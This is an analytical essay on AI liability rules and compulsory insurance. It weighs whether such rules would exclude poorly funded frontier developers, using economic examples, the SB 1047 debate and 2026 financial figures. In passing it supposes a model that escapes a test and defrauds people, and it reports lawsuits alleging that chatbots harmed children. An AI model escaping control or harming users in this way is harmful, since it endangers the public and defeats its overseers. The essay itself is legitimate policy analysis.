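The average of the five estimates is exactly right, but the model still reaches the public. This becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If each has an independent 20% chance of being as optimistic as A, the chance that at least one launches is 67% with five developers and 99% with twenty.

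A $100m premium would stop A whatever it believed about accidents, because A would certainly have to pay it this year. Trout relies on this point in his case for compulsory insurance.

Insurers can suffer from the curse too. If five insurers held the same five estimates, A would buy from the most optimistic one for $20m and launch after all. Trout notes that insurers charge extra when a risk is uncertain, probably to protect themselves from this. If each insurer expected to win only when its estimate was far too low, it would quote five times its estimate, and the cheapest quote would be $100m, which is the right price. A premium well above the insurer's own estimate is therefore not always overcharging. A mutual or a compulsory pool with a monopoly would need this correction less, because developers could not shop around for the most optimistic insurer.

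Weil's alternative to an insurance policy is capital from the developer's own investors. This is weaker protection because the investors most willing to back A are likely to share its optimism, although they do put their own money at risk.

The winner's curse does not depend on a developer's wealth. Developer A might be the richest of the five, and it would avoid the outside check if it insured itself. The argument therefore supports requiring an independent assessment of every developer's risk better than it supports excluding developers with little money. Van der Merwe and colleagues themselves conclude that all developers of sufficiently powerful models should have to take certain precautions, however dangerous the developers believe their models to be.

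There is also little evidence of how strong the effect is among AI developers. Trout thinks the most successful ones probably underestimate the risks substantially, but he infers this from how large and uncertain the risks are. Anthropic is an awkward case for the theory because it is a leading developer run by an apparent pessimist. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and according to Common Dreams the company is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2tn. But his figure concerns AI in general. He could still be too optimistic about his own company's models, or believe the danger would be no smaller if Anthropic stayed out.

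### Side effect, bonus or purpose

People who defend a rule that keeps developers out can have different aims. Weil and Hanson treat exclusion as a side effect of charging the right price. Weil says he wants innovation that does more good than harm. Hanson is less worried than many people about sudden disaster from AI, and wants a policy that helps a great deal if the risk is high and costs little if it is low. Both would consider a rule successful if every developer found cheap cover and stayed in business. Trout welcomes exclusion even less than they do. He sees new barriers to entry as a drawback, and argues for a compulsory pool partly because it would keep them low.

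Others might welcome a smaller field as a bonus, because fewer developers would be racing each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe how this could help, since one company's irresponsible practices might weaken its competitors' reasons to be careful. Weil sees a similar danger when a developer releases a model that helps others catch up with the leaders, who may then rush. But he would address races through antitrust exemptions and international coordination, and does not propose using insurance to reduce the number of developers. An online supporter of Hanson's proposal stated the idea most plainly when he considered what would happen if only a handful of companies could buy cover. He guessed that this would make the world slightly safer by stopping a few reckless companies and slowing the race, but would also concentrate power in the companies that remained. He gave that outcome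 only a 10% chance.

None of the people who proposed these schemes appears to have publicly defended exclusion as the purpose of the rule. Weil's remarks on guns suggest that he would reject it. He writes that lawmakers could ban a weapon if they thought it did more harm than good, and that he doesn't see why liability would be a better way to do so. The writer in Common Dreams wants the government to be able to stop frontier development, but through a licence that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would need as much as Anthropic and OpenAI.

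The lack of people openly defending these rules as a way to limit competition proves little about motives, because an established developer that wanted fewer rivals would have every reason to talk about safety instead. The design of a rule is better evidence. If safer systems need less cover or pay lower premiums, and developers may meet the requirement in several ways, a small developer can take steps to qualify. A fixed sum that ignores how dangerous the model is would exclude developers who cannot cover it, whatever the rule's sponsors intended.

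### Whether uninsurable means unsafe

Weil's proxy works only if the systems insurers refuse are mainly those too dangerous to deploy. Suppose half the systems whose developers apply for cover are too dangerous. If insurers refuse 90% of those and 10% of the others, 90% of the refused systems are too dangerous. If insurers have so little information that they refuse 90% of the dangerous systems and 80% of the others, that share falls to 53%, and a refusal is almost no evidence that a system is too dangerous.

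The present market looks more like the second case. CSIS found that insurers seemed ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from the next round of business policies because they considered the risks too broad. Such an exclusion treats careful and careless developers alike. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that insurers might be unable to cover the largest AI risks, because nobody knows how large they are.

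Cyber insurance offers some evidence that missing data limits what insurers will cover. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most early policies covered only breaches of personal data, because state laws made companies report breaches, which gave insurers some figures to work from. Companies did not have to report ransomware or espionage, and insurers were slower to cover them. Coverage depended on what the law made companies disclose at least as much as on how dangerous each kind of attack was. A law requiring AI developers to report incidents could similarly make some systems insurable without any change to the systems.

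Insurers can also refuse coverage because they have too little capital. An attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service could harm customers everywhere at once, so cyber insurers have limited how much of this risk they take on and kept deductibles high. Insuring a developer poses the same problem if thousands of businesses rely on its model, even if the model is very unlikely to fail.

Compulsory cover conflicts most with correct pricing when a regulator sets the required amount by the worst harm a system could do, as Weil suggests. Suppose one developer's system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $20bn of harm, for an expected harm of $20,000 a year. The developer has $1bn and insurers sell no more than $10bn of cover, so it cannot meet the requirement and is not allowed to deploy. Another developer's system has a one-in-100 chance each year of causing $500m of harm, for an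 expected harm of $5m a year. That developer can easily get $500m of cover and deploy, although its system's expected harm is 250 times as high. The pricing argument supports excluding developers when the price of their risk is too high, but when insurers limit the cover they sell, a developer may be excluded because the insurance industry is too small, which the argument does not support.

A defender of exclusion could reply that nobody can verify a figure like one in a million, and that insurers refuse cover because they don't believe it. This is a fair point and may be a good reason to make a developer wait until somebody can check. But the developer is then excluded because it has not shown that its system is safe enough, and the insurers' refusal no longer counts as evidence that the system is dangerous.

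Nuclear power shows that a technology can be safe even if its operators never have to cover the worst accident. Congress capped their liability in 1957, yet Weil notes that nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas and about as safe as wind and solar. This does not reassure him about AI, because regulators knew how to make a reactor safe, while nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI.

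Some refusals would still suggest that a developer is riskier than its competitors, as when insurers cover four developers and turn away a fifth that gave them the same access and asked for the same terms. Even then, insurers might have refused the fifth because it was new and they knew less about it. Developers also produce much of the evidence that an insurer would examine, and Ramakrishnan calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects, partly because it can discourage developers from looking for risks.

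### The same test for the largest developers

The principle that no company should run a risk it could not pay for would exclude even the richest developers. Weil's example of an ordinary large catastrophe is one that kills a million people, which would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy. At $10m a life, the damages would be $10tn. A developer with $1bn could pay 0.01% of that, and one with $20bn could pay 0.2%. Anthropic's reported valuation of nearly $2tn is about a fifth of the damages, but the company could raise that much only if buyers still paid that price after the disaster. It has also reportedly committed at least $518bn to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel, so its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever money was left.

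For harms this large, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses, which he thinks can deter developers from risking far more harm than insurance covers if near misses are common. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, these damages could make a developer pay in advance for harm 1,000 times the most that insurers will cover. If that limit is $10bn, the total is $10tn, enough for the million deaths. With only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the total is $100bn, or about 10,000 deaths. Nathan Labenz, introducing an interview with Weil in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, observed that such an award could in theory threaten the survival of even the richest companies. Once an award would ruin a company, making it larger has no further effect, so there is a limit to how much the threat can deter even rich developers.

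The case for excluding poorly funded developers is strongest for accidents that a rich developer could pay for and a poor one couldn't. A developer with $20bn could fully compensate the victims of a $20bn accident, while one with $1bn would leave 95% of the loss uncompensated. Both could pay for a $500m accident, and neither could cover more than a tiny fraction of a $10tn one. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the expected harm from frontier AI would come from accidents in the middle range. The more of it that would come from accidents far above $20bn, the less is gained by screening developers by wealth.

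The writer in Common Dreams draws that conclusion and would apply the same licensing rules to every frontier developer, including independent testing before deployment, a power to halt training, and insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms. Executives who certified a model as safe without due care, or overrode safety findings, would be personally liable, and neither their company nor its insurers could pay on their behalf. That threat would not depend on the company's wealth, so it could influence the head of a $2tn developer as well as the founder of a start-up.

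## The case that lost entry is a cost

The case for excluding developers depends on a premium being roughly the right price for the harm a developer might do. Opponents reply that premiums for AI would be far too high, that this overpricing would hurt small developers most, and that the public would lose when those developers gave up. They need only show that some of the excluded developers would have done more good than harm, not that small developers are safe.

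### Premiums for a risk without a record

An insurer that knows how often warehouses burn down and what a fire usually costs can set a premium close to the expected loss. AI insurers have no such figures. CSIS notes that losses linked to generative AI have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for an error by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. It concludes that without a stable average, the premium is a guess. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found that generative AI raised concerns on eight of the nine standard criteria for an insurable risk.

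Insurers who have to guess will probably guess high. The buyers of the catastrophe bonds described earlier would want five to seven times the expected loss. To see how that affects entry, suppose that twenty firms with $1bn each want to join the first section's invented industry, where care costs $20m a year and a careful firm still causes $20m of expected harm. Before those costs, the least profitable firm would make $15m a year, the next $25m, and so on up to $205m. The law requires full cover, and insurers can see which firms take care.

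| Premium | Yearly cost of entering | Firms that enter | Yearly gain lost by keeping out worthwhile firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the expected loss | $40m | 17 | None |
| Three times the expected loss | $80m | 13 | $80m |
| Six times the expected loss | $140m | 7 | $500m |

The three firms earning less than $40m should stay out in any case. The loss grows much faster than the premium, because each increase in the premium excludes more firms, and these are worth more than those already excluded. The figures also leave out any value customers would have gained beyond the price.

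A rich incumbent avoids most of the loading if the law lets it count its own assets toward the requirement or use a captive insurer. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic is paying its settlement from its own funds. Specialist AI insurers cover at most $25m to $50m per customer. A start-up that had to show $300m of cover would need six to twelve such policies, from insurers willing to share the risk, while an incumbent could cover any shortfall itself.

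With fewer firms, customers would pay more. In the standard textbook model of a few firms selling the same product, suppose that demand falls steadily as the price rises, that nobody would pay more than $100 for a unit of service, and that each unit costs $20 to supply. The price is then about $33 with five equal firms and about $47 with two. Real AI companies also compete on quality, so a smaller field could also leave users with less variety, such as fewer models for less common languages or unusual scientific work.

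The survivors would probably gain political power too. A rule worth $100m a year to the industry is worth $5m to each of twenty equal firms but $25m to each of four, so each of the four has more reason to pay for lobbying instead of leaving it to the others. Officials who depend on the same few companies for advice and software may also find it hard to refuse them.

### What investors and founders said

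The fullest statement of these objections came during the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, although the bill was milder than Weil's or Trout's proposals. It required reasonable care but not insurance.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 2 August. It argued that large software companies have many lawyers to deal with safety certificates and audits, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It also rejected Wiener's assurance that the $100m threshold protected start-ups, claiming that even early-stage ones routinely spent more than that on training. But its evidence was that many had raised more than $100m, not that they had spent that much on one model. It listed three existing models above a lower computing threshold, and these came from Google, Meta and,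 probably, OpenAI.

The firm also predicted that advancing technology would bring many start-ups under the bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California Bill SB 1047* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that computing gets cheaper so quickly that a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape regulation. The coalition's reading fits the bill's main test better, because that test also required $100m of spending.

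The *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) from NVCA, the venture capital industry's trade association, cited more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups that had raised money since 2020. Hardly any of them would have trained a model large enough for the bill to cover, so the number is relevant only if the bill would have hurt them indirectly.

SB 1047 attached penalties to building a model instead of to misusing one, which Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for start-ups, called "a clear signal against model development". Engine argued that some companies would decide not to build models, leaving the thousands of start-ups that build products on other people's models with fewer and worse ones to choose from. This argument holds even if no start-up ever crosses the bill's threshold, and it would apply more strongly to strict liability or an insurance mandate. Engine did not estimate the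 size of the effect.

The investors in this debate had interests of their own. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* notes that the start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI. Lovely's *Lies and deception* accuses Andreessen Horowitz of misleading the public about the bill, but accepts that other critics, including Dean Ball, argued in good faith. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, reports that by December 2024 Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and one of the bill's most forceful opponents, was saying he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate.

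Ball wrote in 2025 that many states were advancing much broader negligence rules for AI without a similar outcry, and that some technology companies even supported them.

Opponents of liability can now cite the bankruptcy of Character.AI. Two former Google engineers founded the company, which lets users chat with invented characters, and investors valued it at $1bn in 2023. Families sued it and Google, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children and led some to suicide. The two companies agreed to settle several of the suits in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and will close if it can't find a buyer. Google, which faced the same plaintiffs, could easily absorb the cost.

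The lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8m to $9m a month, mainly because of computing and salaries. At that rate, its listed assets of between $50m and $100m would run out in roughly six months to a year, even without a judgment against it. Supporters of compulsory insurance can also cite the case, because the company hopes to resolve the remaining claims through the bankruptcy court, where the families with those claims must compete with its other creditors for what is left.

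### Open-weight models

Liability rules are hardest to adapt to developers that publish their models' weights, because these developers cannot see what users do with a model, charge for its use, or withdraw it once people have copied it.

Suppose two developers have the same model. Its use has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10bn of harm, so the expected harm is $10m a year. The model is worth $500m a year to its users. One developer keeps the weights private, earns $100m a year by selling access, pays a fair premium of $10m and continues. The other would give the weights away and earn nothing, but would still owe the $10m, so it doesn't release the model, even though the expected benefit is fifty times the expected harm. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability rests on the same gap between private and public benefit, and for a developer that gives its model away the private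 benefit is close to zero.

The closed developer can also reduce its risk after release. If it catches customers using the model for hacking, it can block them and retrain the model. The open developer can improve the next version, but the old copies will keep circulating. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, who complained of "indefinite liability" for hostile retraining. An open developer that bought insurance a year at a time would have to keep renewing it long after it had lost interest in the model, and the insurer would have no way to inspect the users.

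Critics of SB 1047 feared that companies such as Meta would respond by keeping their model weights private, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. In the same article, Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs a Stanford AI institute that takes some funding from Google and IBM, said the bill "might protect the Big Tech". The AI Alliance, a group of organisations that favours open development, expected start-ups to lose access to advanced models and rely more on proprietary ones. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reports the complaint that liability would fall on open-source developers who weren't seeking a profit. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the bill an attack on open source in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*.

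A model is more dangerous if its developer can't recall it, so a fair premium for it should be higher. If the expected harm in the example were $600m a year instead of $10m, nobody should publish the weights, however generous the developer's motives. But the objection is partly sound, because the developer pays a premium for the harm expected from a free model and receives nothing for its benefit. The subsidy Weil proposes would correct this if a government could measure the benefit of something with no price, which is difficult. A time limit on liability, like the five years in the ARCH Act, helps less because the developer has no revenue from the model during those years.

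A rich company can pay for an open model out of its other earnings, so these rules would burden Meta much less than a university or a new firm. Even so, Meta might decide that the goodwill it earns from releasing one was no longer worth the expense.

### Objections to special liability rules for AI

Ball argues more broadly in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that many successful American technologies had some protection from lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media. Software companies have protected themselves with contracts that users must accept, and Ball thinks that exposing them to tort law could end two decades of growth. His examples do not show that these technologies needed the protection, and they leave out industries that grew while people could sue them, such as the car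 industry.

He considers keeping the present arrangement the riskiest course for developers, because judges created strict product liability with little help from legislatures and could extend it to AI at any time. As one alternative, he suggests a safe harbour for companies that follow the industry's best practices. A start-up with a better idea could ignore those practices and rely on its liability insurance, so this safe harbour would be easier on newcomers than a licence. He prefers contracts that AI systems would negotiate between a developer and each customer. The developer might promise a florist millions of dollars of cover and a hospital much less, and in return nobody could sue the developer in tort.

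Contracts work better for customers than for third parties, who never had a chance to negotiate. Ball would let the contracts include compensation for them, but he says his scheme probably wouldn't cover catastrophes on its own. He doesn't expect much from liability for catastrophes either. He argues that managers tend to ignore such extreme losses, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them only a weak incentive to prevent them. If he is right, catastrophe liability could discourage investors from backing new developers while doing little to make existing ones careful. He thinks collective insurance like the nuclear industry's may eventually be the answer, once people understand the risks better.

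Ball mainly objects to making developers pay for what their customers do. He has compared developers to a telephone company, which fraud victims cannot sue just because the swindler used a phone. But he accepts that a developer should face tort claims if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people. That concession covers many of the accidents that worry Weil most.

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the same law should apply whether a person or an algorithm causes the harm, because a job applicant rejected for his race suffers the same injury either way. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), he warns that AI-specific rules discourage companies from using AI in fields such as lending and health care, where a well-tested system might be fairer than people are. Large companies can afford the audits, lawyers and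 insurance, but he expects start-ups and nonprofits to drop out.

Lyons was writing about Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and New York City's on hiring software, so his argument needs some adjustment for frontier developers. If training a frontier model is as dangerous as blasting, which already carries strict liability, treating the two alike is consistent with his principle. The principle is a stronger objection to Weil's proposed punitive damages for a disaster that never happened, which no other industry has to pay.

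### Whether incumbents want these rules

Critics often suspect that large companies support costly rules to keep out competitors. If a rule costs an incumbent $50m a year but excludes a rival that would have taken $80m of its annual profits, the incumbent gains $30m a year. If incumbents generally saw liability this way, the richest developers would lobby for it.

Large technology companies have mostly not supported stricter liability rules. They opposed SB 1047, probably because it was aimed at them and not at start-ups, according to Transformer. In 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, a proposed liability shield in Illinois. Anthropic opposed the bill, which its head of state government relations called a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, under which developers would publish safety plans,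 report serious incidents and pay for certain harms to children. That is some support for the suspicion that large companies favour rules that burden smaller rivals, since a large company can spread the cost of plans and reports over more revenue. It is equally consistent with Anthropic's stated reason, that companies building powerful technology should be accountable for it.

Incumbents have good reason to oppose liability on its own, since it mainly costs companies that can pay, as the earlier example of a liability shield showed. An insurance mandate mainly burdens companies that can't, especially if a rich company can meet it with its own assets while a poor one has to buy a policy. The lobbying record therefore counts against the idea that incumbents want liability to protect them from competition. It doesn't settle how they would treat an insurance mandate, because neither SB 1047 nor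 the Illinois bills contained one. A company may also still profit from a rule it opposed, if the rule hurts its rivals more.

### Reducing the cost of exclusion

Thresholds are the usual answer to the start-ups' complaint. They can exempt nearly all of the 4,200 companies in the venture capitalists' letter, but not a new company that wants to compete at the frontier, because it would have to cross the threshold to get there. Losing that kind of company would raise prices the most.

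Some legislators also leave out thresholds. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, would make any business that offers a chatbot strictly liable for injuries to its users, even if it took all reasonable care. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* notes that the bill could cover a company that merely puts a customer service assistant on its website. The penalty would be $5,000 per violation, so 200 violations would cost a small shop $1m. Neither house has passed the bill.

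Insurance cover that grows with a developer's activity, as Trout suggests, would burden a challenger less than a fixed sum. If the law required $20m of cover for every $100m of revenue, a company with sales of $50m would need a $10m policy and one with $10bn would need $2bn. But, like a revenue threshold, this rule would require nothing of a developer with a frontier model and no sales. Basing the requirement on a model's capabilities would include that developer, but it would also bring back most of the cost to newcomers.

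The complaint also doesn't account for the different interests of small technology companies. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims, and CSIS says other developers offer comparable terms. A clinic that pays $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000 if the model's mistake cost it $1m. Small companies that use AI therefore already bear much of the risk. A rule that let injured patients collect from the developer would help the clinic, even if it burdened a start-up training models.

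Trout notes that some scholars think insurance encourages competition, because small companies struggle to spread their risks without it. One large judgment could bankrupt a start-up that has no insurance. This is a good argument for making cover easier to buy, but it supports a mandate only if insurers respond by selling affordable policies.

The most important reply is that the companies a mandate is most likely to exclude, those with little money and no revenue, are also the ones that liability deters least. In the example at the start of this section, liability alone would cost each of the twenty firms only $5m a year if it took no precautions, so all twenty would enter and be careless. Together they would earn $2.2bn a year and cause $2bn of expected harm, for a net gain of $200m.

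If the premium is six times the expected loss, only seven firms enter, and all of them take care. The net gain is $245m if the loading (the part of the premium above the expected loss) is entirely wasted, and $945m if it is all profit for insurers. So a badly overpriced mandate can still be better than none. At seven times the expected loss, the gain if the loading is wasted falls to $125m, which is less than liability alone achieves.

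Those results hold only if insurers can recognise a careful firm. If they cannot, the fair premium rises to $100m a year, as in the first section, and charging three times that would keep out all twenty firms, including those whose entry would have been worthwhile.

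## The case that the rules would hardly change the field, tested on 2026 figures

Both the defenders and the critics of exclusion assume that liability and insurance rules would change which companies develop AI. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, doubted this before ChatGPT existed. In *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization* (2021), she responded to critics who warned that strict liability would leave a few well-financed companies with a virtual monopoly. Lior argued that a few companies were already taking over the industry, that this had no substantial connection with strict liability, and that small companies could buy insurance to soften the rule's effect on their ability to enter and compete.

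Funding has remained concentrated in a handful of companies, although no American statute makes frontier developers strictly liable. Anthropic raised $81.3bn in its initial public offering in November 2026, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $85.7bn in June (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). So Lior was probably right that something other than liability drives the concentration, but a liability rule could still add to it. Her point about insurance depends on whether insurers will sell small developers adequate cover.

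### Computing costs as the larger barrier

A newer form of the argument is that a company without billions of dollars for computing can't develop frontier AI, whether or not it has to buy insurance. Trout makes a similar point when he says that AI development tends towards natural monopoly anyway. Anthropic spent $7.3bn on computing in 2025, when its revenue was $4.6bn, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which draws on the company's filing with American securities regulators. It spent nearly $9bn in the first half of 2026 and about $5bn in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). These sums include the cost of serving customers as well as training.

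An insurance premium can shrink the field even when computing costs exclude more companies than the premium does. Suppose that training competitive models costs $1bn a year and that eight companies want to do it, with annual budgets of $100m, $300m, $600m, $1.05bn, $1.15bn, $1.5bn, $10bn and $20bn. Computing costs exclude the first three. A $200m premium then excludes the next two, which cuts the field from five to three. If no company had a budget between $1bn and $1.2bn, the premium would exclude nobody. The argument that the rules would hardly change the field therefore depends on how many real companies can only just afford to compete.

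Premiums are also harder to finance than chips. The French developer Mistral borrowed $830m in March 2026 to buy 13,800 GPUs, the chips on which AI models run (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). Lenders can often repossess chips if a borrower fails, but a spent premium leaves nothing to repossess, so a young company would probably have to pay it with its shareholders' money.

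The comparison with computing is also least reassuring for efficient newcomers, because the less a company spends on computing, the larger a fixed premium is relative to its other costs. Mistral's finance chief says the company can develop models more cheaply than some of its competitors, according to Dagens PS's *Rekord*.

### Which developers could pay $20bn

Trout asked in 2025 whether each frontier developer could pay an unexpected bill of $20bn, a sum he chose because he thought no company's insurance policies added up to more. It is a generous estimate of what insurers could cover, but a poor guide to the cost of a catastrophe. He was confident that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, as each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought many of the start-ups would go bankrupt and leave their victims only partly compensated.

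His figures for the start-ups are now badly out of date, as the table shows. The late-2026 column converts Mistral's euro figures at the exchange rate implied by its March loan.

| Developer | Trout's figures, mid-2025 (superseded) | Late 2026 | Could it pay $20bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue of about $2bn a year, valuation of $60bn | $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments in June, then about $105bn from new shares | Yes |
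| OpenAI | Revenue of $3.7bn in 2024, valuation of $300bn | Over $130bn on its balance sheet in September, with a quarterly operating loss of $13.5bn | Yes, for now |
| xAI | Revenue of about $100m a year, valuation of $80bn | Part of SpaceX, which raised $85.7bn in June | Yes, if SpaceX pays |
| Mistral | Revenue of about $30m a year, valuation of $6bn | About $3.5bn raised in September, valuation of about $24bn | No |

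Anthropic's finances have changed most. It had raised $141.1bn by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7bn of it. In November it sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, for about $79bn, and raised another $26bn in a private sale to technology companies. That brings the total to about $237bn, before fees and excluding anything it has earned or spent since June. A $20bn judgment would take about 8% of that, though much of the money is already committed to computing contracts.

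OpenAI's position is less secure. It had more than $130bn on its balance sheet at the end of September and about $750bn of computing commitments to meet by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Its latest quarterly operating loss, including pay in shares, was about $13.5bn, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times. If all of that loss were cash, the balance would last nearly ten quarters at that rate, and a $20bn judgment would shorten this period by about one and a half quarters.

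Trout thought OpenAI might meet a large liability by raising more money, but OpenAI is now having difficulty raising $20bn even without a disaster. In September it wanted $30bn at a valuation of at least $1.4tn. By December it had cut this to $20bn at $1.25tn and given investors more time. OpenAI could pay such a liability from what it already has, but it could not count on replacing the money.

How much victims could claim from xAI depends on its corporate structure. Trout judged xAI safer than the other start-ups because Elon Musk stood behind it and it ran a supercomputer with 200,000 chips, worth about $4bn if it owned them. Its parent, SpaceX, now has far more resources. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5bn for computing by 2029, or about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic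 AI risks to humanity* (2026). But if xAI is legally a separate company, victims could ordinarily claim only what it owns.

Mistral clearly could not pay the bill. Its September funding round, the largest ever for a European technology company, would cover about a sixth of it. The Canadian developer Cohere had about $100m of annualised revenue in May 2025, according to Trout, and even tenfold growth since then would only bring it to Mistral's level. Imbue, the smallest developer on his list, had revenue below $10m a year and a valuation of about $1bn. Newer laboratories with no sales have only their investors' money, so one that had raised $3bn could pay at most 15% of the bill.

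The gap between developers that can pay and those that can't is therefore much wider than it was when Trout wrote. Even then he concluded, to his own surprise, that a lack of assets was not the industry's main problem. He supported this with a guess about two people, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He doubted that they would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20bn in cash, or even $80bn, because they care more about winning the race.

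These figures support Lior on strict liability alone. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20bn of harm. Anthropic would expect to pay $20m a year, which it earned in under three hours in the third quarter. If Mistral could pay at most $5bn, it would expect to pay $5m a year, about half a percent of its sales. Neither sum would keep a company out of the industry. Even if the chance were 1 in 20, Anthropic's expected payment of $1bn a year would be about 1.5% of its sales.

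The threat of Weil's punitive damages, by contrast, now has real force against the richest developers. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction led to an award of $80bn after a small accident. Anthropic could pay that with about 60% of what it held in June. The threat lacked that force when Anthropic's whole valuation was $60bn. Mistral would go bankrupt long before paying in full.

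### The cover that insurers sell

Lior's second reply depends on a working insurance market. Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50m, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. OpenAI reportedly has $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, the most any developer is known to have. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells such policies and gains from the impression of a shortage, but Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh also says there is too little cover for every part of the risk, though he adds that this is changing.

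AI Central's *The coverage gap* cites an estimate by Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon that insurers could absorb a $400m or $500m loss from a single company. Insurers worry more about a fault in one widely used model causing thousands of claims at once.

Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that the company may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on commercially reasonable terms, or at all. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can identify, so the filing is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with what the brokers and insurers say. CSIS reports that both Anthropic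 and OpenAI have looked into setting up captive insurers, and argues that a captive only moves money within a company and adds no capacity to the wider insurance market.

Ordinary business insurance is beginning to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording that most American commercial insurers use, introduced two optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury and for advertising injury, which includes defamation and some copyright claims. The other removes cover only for advertising injury. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries by April. Many insurers have not used the exclusions yet. AIG says it has no plans to, and Marsh has told insurers that it will advise clients to buy from other insurers if they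 use the exclusions.

Companies that use AI rather than develop it hold most of these policies, but the exclusions could still hurt a small developer. Trout notes that general liability and cyber policies are practically a condition of selling to large businesses. If a start-up's insurer adopts the broader exclusion, a hospital might refuse to sign a contract with it. The same hospital might still buy from OpenAI without better protection, because CSIS finds that large customers accept terms from the few frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers. A thin insurance market can therefore favour established developers even before any legislature mandates insurance.

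Small companies that only use AI have better prospects. Munich Re's HSB division began selling AI liability cover to small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. The cover would pay, for example, if a chatbot's instructions for installing an appliance caused water damage. A policy can also help a young company win over investors and regulators, because it shows that an outsider has tested the product and is willing to take on some of its risk. Lior's prediction that insurance would help small companies is starting to come true for businesses that build on other people's models, but not for companies that train frontier models.

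### The price of a $2bn policy

Trout's conversations with insurers suggested a price of 6% to 10% of the limit a year for the few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover they might sell. At those rates, a $300m policy would cost $18m to $30m a year. A cyber policy of the same size would typically cost $150,000 to $1.5m, and insurance against a technology company's professional mistakes $900,000 to $9m.

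These are estimates from 2025, not prices of policies anyone has sold. Kalinich's estimate of what insurers could absorb and OpenAI's reported policy both fit Trout's ceiling of about $500m, but Aon arranged that policy, and all three figures may reflect the opinions of the same few people. Ten per cent is also about what Reti and Weil expected investors to charge for catastrophe bonds.

The smallest policy that Trout's narrow mandate would accept is $2bn. If an insurer were willing to sell one for an annual premium of 10% of the cover, it would cost $200m a year, or $120m at 6%. If insurers expected to pay out the full $2bn once a century, a fair premium would be $20m a year, so nine-tenths of the $200m would be loading, the amount charged above expected payouts. If they expected to pay it out once every ten years, $200m would be fair.

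The table's yearly sales figures are recent monthly or quarterly sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's $68bn, for instance, is four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.96bn. Mistral expected its annual recurring revenue to pass $1bn in 2026, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*.

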